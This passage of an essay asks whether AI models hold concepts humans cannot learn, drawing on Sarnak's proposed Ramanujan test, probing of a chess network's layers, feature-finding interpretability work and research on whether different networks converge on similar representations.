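The models learned from human mathematics and so started with our concepts, which is another reason to be careful about treating these proofs as evidence of alien thought. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test in which a machine would start without those concepts, as AlphaZero did in chess. As Gamburd describes it, the machine would get no outside data or theory, only a deep conjecture by the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and would have to determine whether it is true. Sarnak expects it to fail, because the known proof depends on large theories that mathematicians developed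 over decades. If it succeeded, he thinks we might have proofs of important theorems without understanding why they are true. Even then, we couldn't say much about whether the machine's new concepts were permanently beyond us until someone had tried to teach them to us.

### Concepts inside models

Researchers can also look for unfamiliar concepts directly in the numbers inside a neural network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays as well as a grandmaster. They tested how accurately they could detect human concepts, such as the knight outpost (an advanced square from which enemy pawns cannot drive the knight away), at different stages of the network's processing. Accuracy reached 85 per cent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues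 describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

If half the positions contain an outpost, someone who guesses will be right 50 per cent of the time, so we may learn very little from the deeper layers about the concepts the researchers tested. People might still be able to understand what those layers do contain. The network may combine familiar concepts in a way that is harder to detect, or it may use new ones that players could learn, as the four grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's.

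In *Xeno-Interpretability*, published in September 2026, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues distinguish between *locating* a representation in a model and saying what it *means*. Researchers can sometimes do both. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic located a pattern in Claude's network that was active when Claude processed text or images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, Claude kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated answers.

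Suppose researchers instead found a pattern that was active for certain sentences about law, certain chemical formulas and certain knitting instructions. They could reliably change the model's answers by strengthening it and predict which new sentences would activate it by running the network. They would have located the pattern and could model what it does. But if nobody could explain what the sentences had in common, they would not grasp it, and they would be in roughly the same position as we were with the visitors who called some things "florn".

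The pattern in such a case might be an accident of training that doesn't correspond to anything useful, or several ordinary concepts mixed together. People might also learn to recognise it from thousands of examples and gradually find words for it. Researchers would have to rule out these possibilities before they had good evidence of a concept that humans could not translate, and they would need even better evidence to show that the failure was permanent. Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to search for untranslatable concepts but don't present one. They also argue that some properties have no finite description, but a greater mind would share those limits.

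### Do different networks form the same concepts?

If very different learners end up with similar concepts, we have some reason to expect we could understand a new learner. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, which they called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They compared networks that learned from pictures with networks that learned from text. In a picture network, for example, photographs of a cello and a guitar may be among the closest to a photograph of a violin. If captions describing a cello and a guitar are also among the closest to the violin's caption in a text network, the two networks represent the violin similarly. Huh and colleagues found that better networks were more similar in this way.

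In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that part of this apparent agreement came from the method used to measure it. Larger networks can score as more similar simply because they are larger. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured the similarity again. If two networks score 0.60 with the right captions and 0.55 with the wrong ones, most of the 0.60 has nothing to do with what the pictures show.

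After this correction, most of the evidence that networks converge on the same overall arrangement disappeared. Networks still matched to a significant extent in which things they placed close together, but not in the distances between them.

This weaker result is still evidence against the idea that every network has its own separate concepts. It also lets us start translating an unfamiliar concept by checking which familiar things the network places near it. But people took the pictures and wrote the captions, so we would expect networks trained on them to share some of our ideas about what is similar. McGrath's findings are better evidence on this point because AlphaZero found many of our chess concepts without learning from our games, although people did invent the game.

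An average can also hide the cases that matter most for a strict tier. Two networks might have the same neighbours for 99 concepts out of 100 and completely different neighbours for the last one. They would score as very similar, even if that last concept was the only one no human could learn.
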